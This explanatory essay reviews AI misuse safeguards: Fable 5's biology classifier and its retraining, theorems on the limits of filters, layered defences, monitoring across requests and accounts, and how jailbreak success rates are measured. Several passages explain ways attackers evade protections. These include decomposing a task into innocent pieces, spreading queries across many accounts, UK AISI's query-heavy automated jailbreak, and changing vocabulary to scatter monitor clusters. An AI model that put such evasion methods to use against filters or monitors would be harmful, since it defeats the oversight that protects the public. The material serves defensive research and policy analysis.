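At launch, the margin covered almost all of biology because the filter was still crude. Anthropic's tests showed that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user abilities not available elsewhere. Refining the filter first would have delayed general release by weeks or months.

Over the following weeks, Anthropic rewrote the rules for the biology filter to describe harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. It then generated new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. After this August update, the company measured an 85% drop in the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model. Fable 5 could now help people interpret lab results, understand symptoms and study biology, and it could give doctors more help with clinical work.

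This improvement came from a better filter, not just a higher threshold, which would have let through more dangerous requests along with the harmless ones. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but that statement gives no miss rate, and an outsider can't tell from the 85% figure whether the filter became weaker against attackers.

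### What researchers objected to

Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that, the day after launch, asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model. By the time the article appeared, Fable 5 answered the question normally. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a backlash over the rerouting of questions about biological and chemical research. Anthropic had promoted the model as a tool for drug discovery, so the people it hoped to attract were among those most likely to be blocked.

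The angriest complaints concerned a different restriction, Anthropic's plan to secretly make Fable 5's answers worse for users who appeared to be developing an advanced language model. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling". According to Understanding AI, some critics worried that the restriction would keep academics from measuring the model properly, and others argued that the secrecy made any Anthropic release hard to trust. One critic quoted in Fortune (2026) argued that concentrating such capabilities in this way slows scientific progress. Within about a day, Anthropic gave up the secrecy and agreed to switch these users openly to Opus 4.8.

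Openly switching models still causes problems for people who test them. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because the filters blocked some of their test questions and sent others to Opus 4.8. Counting Opus 4.8's answers means the score partly measures the wrong model, while leaving them out makes the test easier or narrower.

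Anthropic replied to biologists that it knew the block would be frustrating, but that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. It cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain biological and chemical weapons programmes, and argued that skilled attackers know how to disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. A broad block at launch let everyone else use the model while the company improved the filter.

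This is a reasonable defence of a temporary measure, and the August update supports it. The defence is less convincing for virologists and drug designers, whose normal work still went to the weaker Opus 5 after the update. Classifying their requests more accurately may not be enough, because the filter would also need information about who is asking. Anthropic promised such researchers separate access to its most capable models, and its Life Sciences Verification Program now offers life science professionals versions of Claude Mythos, Opus and Sonnet with looser restrictions on biology.

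## Whether a filter can ever be complete

A complete filter would block every harmful exchange and let every harmless one through. Existing filters make both kinds of error, and three groups of theorists have argued that better engineering can't eliminate them. One argument is that filters do less computing than the model they guard, another is that a text doesn't always show whether it is harmful, and the third is that training makes bad behaviour rare without removing it. All three rest on assumptions that only partly fit a commercial chatbot.

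### Less time than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, start with a filter that reads only the prompt. They assume that some prompts make the model produce harmful answers, and that the filter runs much faster than the model and can't look inside it. The filter must also accept most innocent prompts, of which there are a great many. They also assume that *time-lock puzzles* exist. Anyone can quickly lock a message in such a puzzle, but opening it takes a fixed amount of work, which extra computers don't speed up.

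Imagine a mailroom guard who may spend one minute on each parcel, and a recipient who has all day. Someone sends a box that takes an hour to open and looks just like the ordinary parcels the guard has to let through. The guard can stop it only by stopping ordinary parcels too. Ball and colleagues prove the equivalent for prompts. For a suitable model and any much faster filter,

Pr[filter blocks a hidden harmful prompt] ≈ Pr[filter blocks an innocent prompt].

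A filter that blocks 1% of innocent prompts would therefore catch only about 1% of these attacks.

The result holds for "a suitable model", so the proof needs only one model that filters can't protect. Ball and colleagues built one whose behaviour they call "contrived". In the version published in 2026, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, they argue that one example is enough because a filter imposed from outside should work for every model. That makes sense for a regulator who can't see the weights, but a commercial provider only has to protect its own model, which it trained and can inspect.

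Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) concludes that the results should hold for any filter-based system, now or in the future. This goes further than the theorem, which doesn't show that ChatGPT or Claude contains such a weakness. But the article also reports that a much simpler disguise, inspired by this work, got past the filters of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok because the filters couldn't decode it. The difference in computing power between a filter and its model is a weakness even where the proof doesn't strictly apply.

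The size of that difference also matters. If the model can run for t steps, the proof typically covers only filters limited to about t^ε steps, where ε is between 0 and 1. As an invented example, if t is a trillion and ε is one half, the limit is a million steps. A filter that did a tenth as much work as the model would far exceed this limit, so the theorem wouldn't cover it.

A provider could use a filter as capable as the model. Ball and colleagues object that the provider might then use the filter in place of the model, and that someone would still have to make the filter safe. This objection isn't decisive, because a second copy of a model can check the first copy's output without seeing the attacker's original message, as in the layered defence by Bayoumi and colleagues, though the provider has to pay for the extra computing. Ball and colleagues conclude that spending on safety must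 match or exceed spending on capability, but the theorem supports a weaker claim, that a filter with vastly less computing power than the model can't offer a guarantee.

The theorem does not cover filters that read the model's activations, such as Anthropic's and Google's probes. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) describes separate guard models as the best defence available with only black-box access, but a provider has more access than that. If a model recovers a hidden request while processing the prompt, a probe might detect it, or the model might refuse. The theorem neither rules out nor guarantees either outcome.

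Ball and colleagues also prove a limit on filters that read the prompt and reply together. It holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model, but only for harm that would take far more time to identify than the filter has, such as a complex business plan that subtly leads a company to exclude certain clients. They acknowledge that if harm is easy to recognise, a reply filter is trivial to build. Plain instructions for making a known poison are much closer to this easy case, so reading the reply remains a good defence against many attacks that get past a prompt filter.

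A third result covers filters that rewrite prompts, as AlcaTRAz does. It applies only to edits that a watermark hidden in the text could survive, so it doesn't show whether AlcaTRAz's punctuation would disrupt such an attack.

### When the text doesn't show the harm

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) begins with replies that contain computer programs. Suppose a program runs a calculation and deletes the user's files only if the calculation ends. A filter that could correctly classify every such program as harmful or harmless could also determine whether any given calculation ends. No algorithm can do this for every calculation, so the filter's task is *undecidable*. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to every question about a program's behaviour whose answer is yes for some programs and no for others.

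The theorem assumes unlimited memory and programs of any length. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore doesn't strictly apply to real systems, though they point out that detecting malware is hard in practice too.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows that if a model can produce every finite text, a perfect filter exists if and only if an algorithm can decide, for each text, whether the rules forbid it. If no such algorithm exists, any filter that stops every forbidden text also blocks infinitely many permitted ones.

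A chatbot has a maximum reply length, so its possible replies are finite in number. A perfect filter therefore exists in principle, as a table with the right verdict for each reply. For replies of just 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, the table would have about 10^470 entries. Amer and colleagues also show that no general method can produce a perfect filter from the length limit alone. One may still be possible to build for a particular chatbot, but knowing that it exists gives an engineer little help.

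Many rules avoid the problem. A filter can enforce a list of banned phrases exactly, and it can test a program by running it if the program is sure to stop within a known time. For an assistant that acts through tools, a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on listed actions if it sees every action and can stop it. But the harm from a chat reply depends on what the reader does with it later, where the provider has no such monitor. Amer and colleagues prove that this kind of harm is undecidable, but their proof covers only an idealised reader who carries out instructions exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They warn that it isn't a theorem about persuading people.

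Another argument from Glukhov and colleagues does apply to short replies. If the model can write its answer in any reversible code the user describes, and the filter is given only the reply, not the code, then any text could stand for any other. A filter that treats a coded text the same way as its original would therefore have to block every text or none.

In a deployed system, however, the user has to explain the code to the model somewhere, and an exchange classifier reads that explanation too. In the 2024 version, *Position*, Glukhov and colleagues concede that the strict result doesn't apply to filters that combine prompts and replies. Such a filter may still be too weak to work out the code, and then the difference in computing power remains a problem for the provider.

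### Assembling an answer from permitted parts

Even a filter that judged every reply correctly could fail if an attacker combined several harmless replies. Glukhov and colleagues write the forbidden text as

w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ),

where each e is a permitted piece and S is the structure that joins them. The attacker asks for each piece in a separate conversation.

Their most extreme example is a system with only two permitted replies. Each reply can carry one binary digit, so a user who asks enough questions could extract any text the model is able to write. A page of 3,000 characters, at eight digits each, would take 24,000 questions. This works in theory for any system with more than one possible reply, but a limit on the number of questions would make it very slow. The prompt filter would also have to allow such odd requests.

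The main weakness of the argument is that the attacker has to know how to combine the pieces. A chatbot will supply every letter of the alphabet, but someone who already knew how to arrange the letters into a dangerous recipe wouldn't need the chatbot. Splitting a task therefore helps most when the attacker understands the overall plan but lacks the skill for some of the steps. Glukhov and colleagues say the practical risk has to be judged case by case.

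Splitting can also make the answer worse. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found that when the model would answer a task directly, splitting it gave worse results than asking outright, although accuracy improved as attackers divided the task into more questions. A defence that forces attackers to split their requests can therefore worsen the answers they get, even if they eventually succeed.

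This burden may shrink as models improve. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) reports experiments in which more capable models could be better at recovering a forbidden result from scattered pieces, but it doesn't claim that this always happens. The paper can't establish how common such attacks are, because that would require private logs from the providers.

Providers can respond by judging requests together. Sun and colleagues note that earlier work covered the case where a monitor correctly groups all the requests behind one task. The monitor can then track the answers and block the task before it is complete. Sun and colleagues' own limit, described earlier, applies when the provider can't tell which requests belong together.

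*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) treats leakage as a matter of degree, measured by how much more confident an attacker becomes in a forbidden conclusion after k interactions. A defence meets the standard if the expected increase stays below a chosen limit ε, even in the worst case. The paper proposes adding randomness to the replies to achieve this. The guarantee covers only k interactions, and an attacker with several unconnected accounts could exceed that number.

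### Rare behaviour and long prompts

Refusal training makes harmful replies rare but seldom impossible. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that, under certain assumptions, a long enough prompt can bring such behaviour back. They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

P₋ behaves badly, P₊ behaves well, and α is the weight of the bad source before anyone has entered a prompt. Each sentence gets a behaviour score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). For any ε above 0, there is a prompt of length

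(1/β) · (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences after which the model's next sentence has an expected score below γ + ε. The negative number γ is an upper limit on the bad source's expected score, whatever the prompt, and ε sets how close to that limit the attacker wants to get. β measures how easy it is to tell the two sources apart. If P₋ writes a sentence, the logarithm of how much likelier that sentence is under P₋ than under P₊ must average more than β.

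The model behaves as if it were inferring from the text so far which source wrote it. Each sentence typical of P₋ multiplies the odds in favour of P₋ by roughly e^β. The length of the prompt needed to elicit bad behaviour therefore depends only on the logarithm of the weight α, so making that behaviour much rarer adds little to the length.

For Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimate log(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. If they are 20 and 10, and ε is 0.1, the formula gives 2.4 sentences, so three are enough. Here α is about two in a billion, and training that made it a thousand times smaller would add only 0.7 of a sentence. Generating 100 replies and choosing the best-behaved one would add about half a sentence.

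A system prompt helps more in theory, because the length at which an attack is guaranteed to work grows in proportion to the length of the system prompt. In a conversation, the attacker also has to write more to counteract the model's own good replies. But when Wolf and colleagues tested Llama 2, a standard safety prompt delayed the bad behaviour by only about one sentence.

They suggest that a limit on prompt length could in theory protect a model. However, the formula gives a length at which some prompt is sure to work, and shorter ones may work too, so keeping prompts below that length does not guarantee safety. A chatbot that accepted only two sentences would also be of little use.

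Some of the assumptions are hard to check in a deployed model. One can always divide a model's output into better and worse parts, but the parts must also stay easy to tell apart as the prompt grows. Wolf and colleagues couldn't extract the two sources from a real model, so they used a separately trained model in place of P₋. They tested traits and opinions such as agreeableness and opposition to immigration. Writing one disagreeable sentence takes no special knowledge, whereas help with a weapon usually has to be long and correct. The theorem covers only the next sentence, and a prompt can't bring out knowledge the model doesn't have.

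The theorem also leaves out filters. The prompts in the proof work because they are far more typical of the bad source than of the good one, which may make them easier for a filter to recognise. An attacker facing a model with filters needs a prompt that changes the model's behaviour and also looks harmless, and Wolf and colleagues don't prove that such a prompt exists.

### The worst case and the typical case

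All three groups ask whether a defence can fail at all. Glukhov and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that attackers may not reliably find the undecidable cases, and that requiring a filter to handle every one may be too strict. A provider also wants to know how often its filter fails in practice.

Amer and colleagues show that their theorem sets no minimum for the average error. For any pattern of use and any small number δ, some finite list of texts makes up more than 1 − δ of the traffic. A filter that passes only the permitted texts on this list stops everything forbidden, and the chance that it blocks a permitted text is less than δ. Building this filter requires judging every text on the list correctly, and if the rule is undecidable, no single algorithm can do that for every possible list.

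Evidence about typical attacks is fairly encouraging. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested known jailbreaks against systems with filters on both prompts and replies. Nearly every technique was detected by at least one filter, though not necessarily the same one each time. The attacks were aimed at the model's refusal training, so the result is weaker evidence about attackers who prepare for the filters.

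Attackers look for the unusual cases, so a low average error can be misleading. Amer and colleagues give a simple bound. If a share p of all uses comes from attackers, each has a chance s of getting a forbidden reply past the filter, and each success does harm of at least λ, then the expected harm per use is at least

p · s · λ.

Suppose one use in 100,000 comes from an attacker, half of those attacks succeed, and each success causes at least $10 million in harm. The expected harm is then at least $50 per use, however well the filter handles ordinary traffic.

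A defence that only makes attacks harder can still reduce this figure, because some attackers will give up or run out of time. A limit on attempts hinders anyone who must search for a working prompt, though not someone who already has one. UK AISI's automated attack took hundreds of thousands of queries. With a cap of 1,000 queries per account, it would have needed hundreds of accounts, which a provider is more likely to notice.

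The theorems give good reason to reject any general promise that a filter will stop all harmful replies and block no harmless ones. Amer and colleagues recommend that a policy instead state the error rate it tolerates for a given pattern of use and kind of attacker. For example, a provider might promise to block at most one in 1,000 harmless biology questions and to stop 99% of harmful requests from testers who get 100 attempts at each. None of the three sets of results shows that such a target is unachievable.

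## Combining layers and monitoring many requests

A filter that misses one attack in ten can still be useful if another safeguard catches most of what it misses. *Defence in depth* means using several safeguards so that an attack doesn't succeed just because one of them fails. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic says it relies on this approach because it suspects that no provider can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. It tries to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce, and uses monitoring to find and stop the attacks that succeed.

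### How much extra layers add

Suppose an attack has to get past an input filter, the model's refusal training and an output filter, and each of them misses 10% of attacks. The chance that all three miss is

P(M₁) · P(M₂ | M₁) · P(M₃ | M₁ and M₂).

M₁ means that the first layer misses the attack, and P(M₂ | M₁) is the chance that the second layer misses an attack that the first missed. If the layers' errors are independent, each factor is 0.1 and only 0.1% of attacks get through. If all three layers fail on the same inputs, the second and third factors are 1, so 10% get through and the extra layers add nothing. Real systems probably fall in between. If each later layer misses half of the attacks that reach it, 2.5% get through, 25 times as many as with independent errors.

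Adding layers can also increase mistaken refusals. Three layers that each block 1% of harmless requests will together block almost 3% if their mistakes are independent, but only 1% if they all make the same mistakes. A provider that adds layers may therefore have to make each one more permissive, or combine their scores before deciding whether to block a request.

Layers are more likely to share blind spots if they work in similar ways. A probe and an external classifier are less likely to make the same errors than two external classifiers are. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, averaging the scores of two external classifiers stopped only slightly more attacks than the better one did alone. Averaging the scores of a probe and one external classifier stopped many more, and used less compute. Anthropic chose the best weights for each pair on the same data it used to compare the pairs, which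 slightly overstates how well every pair performs. But equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and the external classifier, so their advantage is probably real.

Researchers have defeated a layered pipeline by attacking its layers one at a time. They recommend that providers give every refusal the same format and timing, so that an attacker can't tell which layer blocked a request. They also advise against using publicly available models as filters, and recommend testing the pipeline with attacks designed to get past several layers.

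Even a system that misses only 0.1% of attacks will probably let at least one through if an attacker makes 1,000 independent attempts. A provider that judges each attempt separately might never notice that the same attacker also made hundreds of failed attempts.

### Why repeated flags matter

In February 2026, UK AISI reported automated attacks that got past leading filters but triggered very many flags. The attack on Anthropic's filters took about 660,000 queries and cost $330, and the one on OpenAI's took about 800,000 and cost $210. With some further prompting, the jailbreak for Anthropic's system scored 68% on average on harmful biology questions that weren't used to develop the attack. Few people could have done this at the time. The institute spent months on the research, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with the institute's help.

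The cost was trivial, so the main obstacle for an ordinary attacker would be the flags, because their accounts, unlike the institute's, could be banned. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) conclude that the attack is hard to stop in any single interaction, and that providers also need *batch-level monitoring*, which looks for suspicious patterns across many requests.

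Repeated flags on one account are much stronger evidence of misuse than a single flag. If a filter flags 0.05% of harmless exchanges, someone who has 1,000 of them will trigger 0.5 flags on average. If the flags were independent, the chance of ten or more would be less than one in a billion. However, a toxicologist's flags are not independent, because the same kind of legitimate work triggers the filter again and again. A high count is therefore a good reason to review an account, but not to ban it automatically.

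A monitor can also look for patterns in requests that no filter has flagged. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) treats the requests that arrive in a given period as a mixture,

(1 − ρ)P_b + ρP_a,

where P_b is the distribution of ordinary requests, P_a is the attacker's distribution, and ρ is the attacker's share of the traffic. The monitor tests whether the whole batch differs from ordinary traffic, so nobody has to label individual requests. A batch can come from one account, a group of accounts or the whole service. In a batch from one attacking account, ρ may be close to 1. Across a large service it is tiny, and the difference is much harder to see.

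Providers have several ways to collect such evidence or act on it.

| Measure | What it detects or stops | When it acts | Cost in privacy or access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping logs | Nothing alone, but it lets a provider compare requests sent days apart | After the reply | The provider holds confidential text |
| Offline review | Campaigns, and jailbreaks that the filters missed | After the reply, sometimes weeks later | Staff may read flagged conversations |
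| Account suspension | Further misuse from an account already under suspicion | At once, after a decision | A mistake cuts off an honest user completely |
| Rate limits | Attacks that need many queries | During the attack | Heavy users have to wait |
| Rapid retraining | A known jailbreak and similar ones | Days or weeks after discovery | The new filter may block more harmless requests |
| Identity checks | Fake accounts and banned users who return | Before the first message | Users give up anonymity |
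| Trusted access | Use of the strongest abilities by people the provider hasn't vetted | Before the first message | Everyone else goes without |

Rate limits and suspensions affect a long attack differently. At 100 queries a day, one account would take 18 years to send 660,000 queries, but 1,000 accounts could send them in a week. If half of the queries trigger a flag and the provider suspends an account after ten flags, each account would last for about 20 queries, so the attacker would need about 33,000 accounts.

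### Keeping and reading the logs

Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and replies from its Fable and Mythos models for 30 days. This includes those of business customers who previously had *zero data retention*, meaning the provider stores none of their content. Anthropic already kept consumer conversations. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives two reasons. Some attackers send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one will work. Espionage and extortion campaigns may also be visible only when a classifier examines many requests together.

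By default, Anthropic's employees can't read these conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in certain cases, such as when an automated system has flagged the content, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. OpenAI also keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days by default to look for abuse. A patient attacker could spread a project over several months, so the earliest requests might be gone before the later ones looked suspicious.

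Providers' misuse reports give evidence that this kind of monitoring finds real attackers. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had disrupted more than 40 networks, according to Dataconomy (2025). Dataconomy adds that both automated systems and human reviewers examine chats. Opting out of training doesn't prevent this review. Gizmodo quotes OpenAI as saying that it focuses on "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions". A company can report only the campaigns it has found, so these reports don't show how many campaigns monitoring misses.

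### Retraining after a new jailbreak

Logs can also help a provider study a new jailbreak and fix the filter that missed it. After Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's cyber filter, Anthropic announced a retrained filter on June 30, 2026, three weeks after the model's launch. Fable 5 was offline for most of that time under a government order, so the episode doesn't show how much misuse might occur while a provider retrains the filter for a model that is still online.

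For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic plans to start deploying preliminary defences as soon as it confirms their severity. It is also setting up a team to monitor the main jailbreak-reporting channels around the clock, and it has invited outside researchers to submit jailbreaks they find. These measures work well for jailbreaks that people report, but an attacker who keeps a working jailbreak secret and uses it sparingly may leave the provider with no examples to retrain on.

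Retraining against one jailbreak may also leave the underlying weakness in place. UK AISI describes its attack as a general method that can produce new jailbreaks, so blocking only the ones it found would not be enough. Both companies have developed defences against the method itself.

### Checking who the user is

Identity checks and trusted-access programmes add information that a filter can't get from the text. A penetration tester, for example, can show the provider a contract or name an employer.

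The June order barred only foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it could not reliably verify nationality in real time. Slower checks are possible when fewer people need access. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that Mythos 5 was available at launch to the US government, approved biology researchers and partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Covered Models* still lists the latest version, Mythos 5.2, as limited to approved partners. Restricting access protects the strongest abilities better than a filter alone could, but a capable researcher without the right affiliation may be unable to get it.

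Attackers can still take over a vetted account. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some recent attempts at misuse involved credentials stolen from business customers. An identity check at sign-up wouldn't catch the thief, but a monitor might detect sudden unusual activity on the account.

### A harmful project in innocent pieces

Some people carry out harmful projects without ever making a request that looks harmful. In January 2025, a man detonated a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) reports that he had asked ChatGPT several narrow questions, including whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, rather than how to build a bomb.

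In tests, the open filter Llama Guard was worse at recognising the pieces of a split task than ordinary jailbreak prompts. Its AUC was 0.71 on ordinary jailbreak prompts and 0.60 on the pieces. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Training the filter on examples of the same attacks raised these figures to 0.89 and 0.76.

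Next, they judged users instead of individual prompts. Their monitor selects the 30 most suspicious prompts from a user's history, which contained up to 400 prompts in the tests. A language model then reads these prompts and decides whether the user is pursuing something harmful. If so, the system denies the user's later requests. Using the history raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama-3-70B as the judge, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the smaller, specially trained Llama Guard. The larger model may have been better at working out how the prompts were related.

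An attacker can respond by mixing in many harmless requests. A monitor that checks only the latest requests then misses the harmful ones. Keeping the most suspicious requests avoids this problem, but adding harmless requests still caused many more false alarms with every classifier in the study. The monitor also depends on the provider being able to trace all the requests to one user.

### One attacker with many accounts

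That assumption fails if the attacker uses several accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, summarise an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against thirty targets worldwide. A separate program split the campaign into small tasks that looked like ordinary security work. Anthropic later uncovered the operation by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

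Brown and colleagues built their own attack of this kind to test a defence. A weaker model, which couldn't solve any of the chosen security exercises alone, assigned narrow tasks to GPT-5.2 agents that weren't given the overall aim. Together they solved 37% to 40% of the exercises. A monitor that read one session at a time caught this attack only about a fifth as often as earlier types of attack.

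The defence groups similar requests from different accounts. It gives each new request a suspicion score and an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then compares the embedding e with the centre c_j of each existing cluster of requests and chooses the closest,

j\* = argmax_j ⟨e, c_j⟩,

where ⟨e, c_j⟩ is a measure of similarity. If no cluster is close enough, the request starts a new one. When the highest suspicion scores in a cluster add up to more than a set threshold, a language model reads the related requests together and decides whether to refuse the latest one. Comparing a request with cluster centres is much faster than comparing it with every earlier conversation, and about 99% of requests had almost no extra delay.

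The new monitor did moderately better than an ordinary one. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 81% to 87% of campaigns and refused about 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations, while the ordinary monitor caught 75% and refused 2.7%. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 65.8% of campaigns and the ordinary one 55%, when each refused about 1.5% of harmless conversations. A commercial service has far more harmless conversations for every harmful one, and a provider could hardly refuse 1.5% of them. Such a monitor might therefore be more useful there for choosing cases for human review than for blocking requests.

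Six red teamers who fully understood how the monitor worked then attacked it for two months. They found that changing the vocabulary could scatter an attack across clusters and delay its discovery, so the final version compares each request with several related clusters. The monitor was also useful against ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of the same prompt under different user IDs. This result supports UK AISI's recommendation, although it comes from a simulated service.

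Linking accounts is harder still when payment details and network addresses don't connect them. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, studied this problem for *distillation*, in which someone copies a model by training another on its answers. The attacker's goal differs from a jailbreaker's, but the provider has the same difficulty linking accounts. Khilar cites Anthropic's reports of distillation through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in total, and of a single campaign with more than 151 million exchanges through over 3,500 accounts. Anthropic could link the accounts in that campaign because they all used one fixed prompt. The 33,000 accounts in the earlier calculation would exceed both figures, so even a well-funded attacker might struggle to obtain them.

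Khilar mixed 50 attacking accounts into real chat logs. When these accounts sent questions from a standard training dataset, monitors that compared accounts with each other detected the campaign in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. Monitors that judged each account alone caught almost nothing. But the attackers made up at least 14% of the accounts in each test. When their share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no monitor that worked reliably without too many false alarms.

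The main difficulty is that honest users also act in groups. For example, hundreds of students may ask about the same homework on the same evening. Suppose that honest groups whose requests are statistically identical to the attackers' appear in a share π of weeks. If the monitor may raise a false alarm in at most a share α of weeks, Khilar shows that its chance of detecting the attackers in a given week is at most

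α / π.

With α at 1% and π at 20%, the monitor could catch the campaign in at most 5% of weeks, whatever its design. Khilar thinks this limit may apply to services that secretly forward real customers' requests. One such service sent almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or about six per account per day.

Failed attempts trigger flags, so someone still searching for a jailbreak is easier to find than someone who already has one or who asks only for innocent pieces of a harmful task. These last two kinds of user leave much less evidence, so the provider needs other information about their accounts. When Khilar's monitor started with 30% of the attacking accounts already identified, it found at least 96% of the full group. However, the test favored the monitor, which was given the size of the group and had its thresholds fitted to the test data.

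### Customers whose data the provider doesn't keep

Banks, hospitals and law firms often can't let an outside company store their prompts. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Anthropic's 30-day retention rule prompted companies such as Microsoft to restrict internal use. Within three months, Anthropic offered eligible customers temporary access to Fable without retention. Anthropic's real-time filters still apply to these customers' traffic, but it can't compare their conversations later.

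Anthropic's planned replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, stores the data in a cloud account the customer controls. Automated systems examine a rolling window of the customer's traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials. They send any flags to the customer, whose staff investigate, and no Anthropic employee reviews the content. This suits a bank that wants to catch a dishonest employee or a thief with a stolen password. It is much less reassuring if the customer is the attacker, although Anthropic says its enforcement systems still apply.

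OpenAI's system, announced in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), also leaves the content under the customer's control. When the system detects a risk, OpenAI learns the category and severity of the activity but doesn't see the prompts or replies. It can use this information to decide whether to act against the account. The customer can investigate the alert and may share the conversations in an appeal. This gives OpenAI some protection against a malicious customer, but its staff have to judge a disputed case without the text unless the customer provides it.

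OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention from a particular customer if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep and read content that its classifiers flag. But its terms require it to give the customer written notice first, which would also alert an attacker, who could then stop or move elsewhere.

Losing the text of prompts matters less for detecting some attacks than others. A provider could count blocked requests per account without storing any prompts, and that might be enough to notice an attack like UK AISI's. To detect a project split into innocent pieces, a monitor has to compare the pieces themselves. If they pass through several customers' accounts, it also has to compare data that the customers keep separately. Neither company has explained in its announcement whether its system can do that.

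## Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

Researchers usually measure how well a defence works by the attack success rate. Two careful tests of the same defence can produce very different rates, because the rate depends on which harmful requests the testers chose, how many attempts they allowed and how they judged the replies. It also depends on whether the attacker could change method after seeing how the defence responded.

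### What the rate counts

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write the usual definition as

ASR = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[ J(qᵢ, yᵢₜ) = 1 for some t ≤ K ].

The harmful requests are q₁ to qₙ, and yᵢₜ is the model's reply to attempt t at request i. The judge J gives 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The bracket counts a request once if any of up to K attempts succeeded, so the rate is a share of requests, not replies. If K is 100, an attack that gets one harmful reply and 99 refusals for every request scores 100%.

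Some harmful requests succeed without any attack. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 standard harmful requests, unmodified, to three small open models. A judging model classified 24% of Vicuna's replies as harmful, and none of Llama 2's or Qwen3's. An attack on Vicuna with a 30% success rate may therefore have added very little. The MLCommons benchmark makes this comparison by testing each system with and without a standard set of attacks, using the same judge. Across 39 text models, the attacks lowered the average safety score by 19.81 percentage points, and 35 of the models received a lower grade.

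### What repeated attempts do

Suppose each attempt at a request has a 0.5% chance of success. By the formula given earlier for independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 5% after ten attempts, 39% after a hundred and 99% after a thousand.

The same defence would stop 99.5% of attacks in a test that allows one attempt per request and almost none in a test that allows a thousand, and both results would be accurate.

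Repeating a request can work even if the attacker never changes the wording. Nguyen and colleagues sent the same 50 requests to Llama 2 a hundred times each, with the default amount of randomness in Ollama, a program for running open models. With one reply per request, none succeeded. With a hundred, the judging model flagged at least one harmful reply for half of the requests, while the researchers, reading informally, estimated the share at about 42%. Llama 2 is an old and small model, so the figures don't carry over to current chatbots, but if a model picks its words partly at random, a single refusal is weak evidence that it will refuse the same request again.

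The simple formula usually overstates the effect of retrying, because requests differ in difficulty. Imagine that half of the requests have a 1% chance per attempt and the other half have none. The average is still 0.5%, but a thousand attempts will succeed on only half of the requests. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model these differences with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. If testers have measured the success rate after n attempts per request, the predicted rate after a larger number N is

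ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) · (n/N)^α.

The number α comes from the same measurements. It is small when many requests have almost no chance of succeeding on any one attempt, and the success rate then rises slowly with more attempts. If α is 0.4 and half of the requests have succeeded after 100 attempts, the formula predicts 80% after 1,000. Treating all requests as equally difficult would give 99.9%. In Feng and colleagues' tests, predictions for 1,000 attempts based on 100 were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

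Researchers still disagree about the exact curve. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) replaces the Beta distribution with a log-normal one. With this change, the share of unbroken requests eventually shrinks faster than it can under Feng and colleagues' formula. Predictions far beyond the measured number of attempts are therefore risky.

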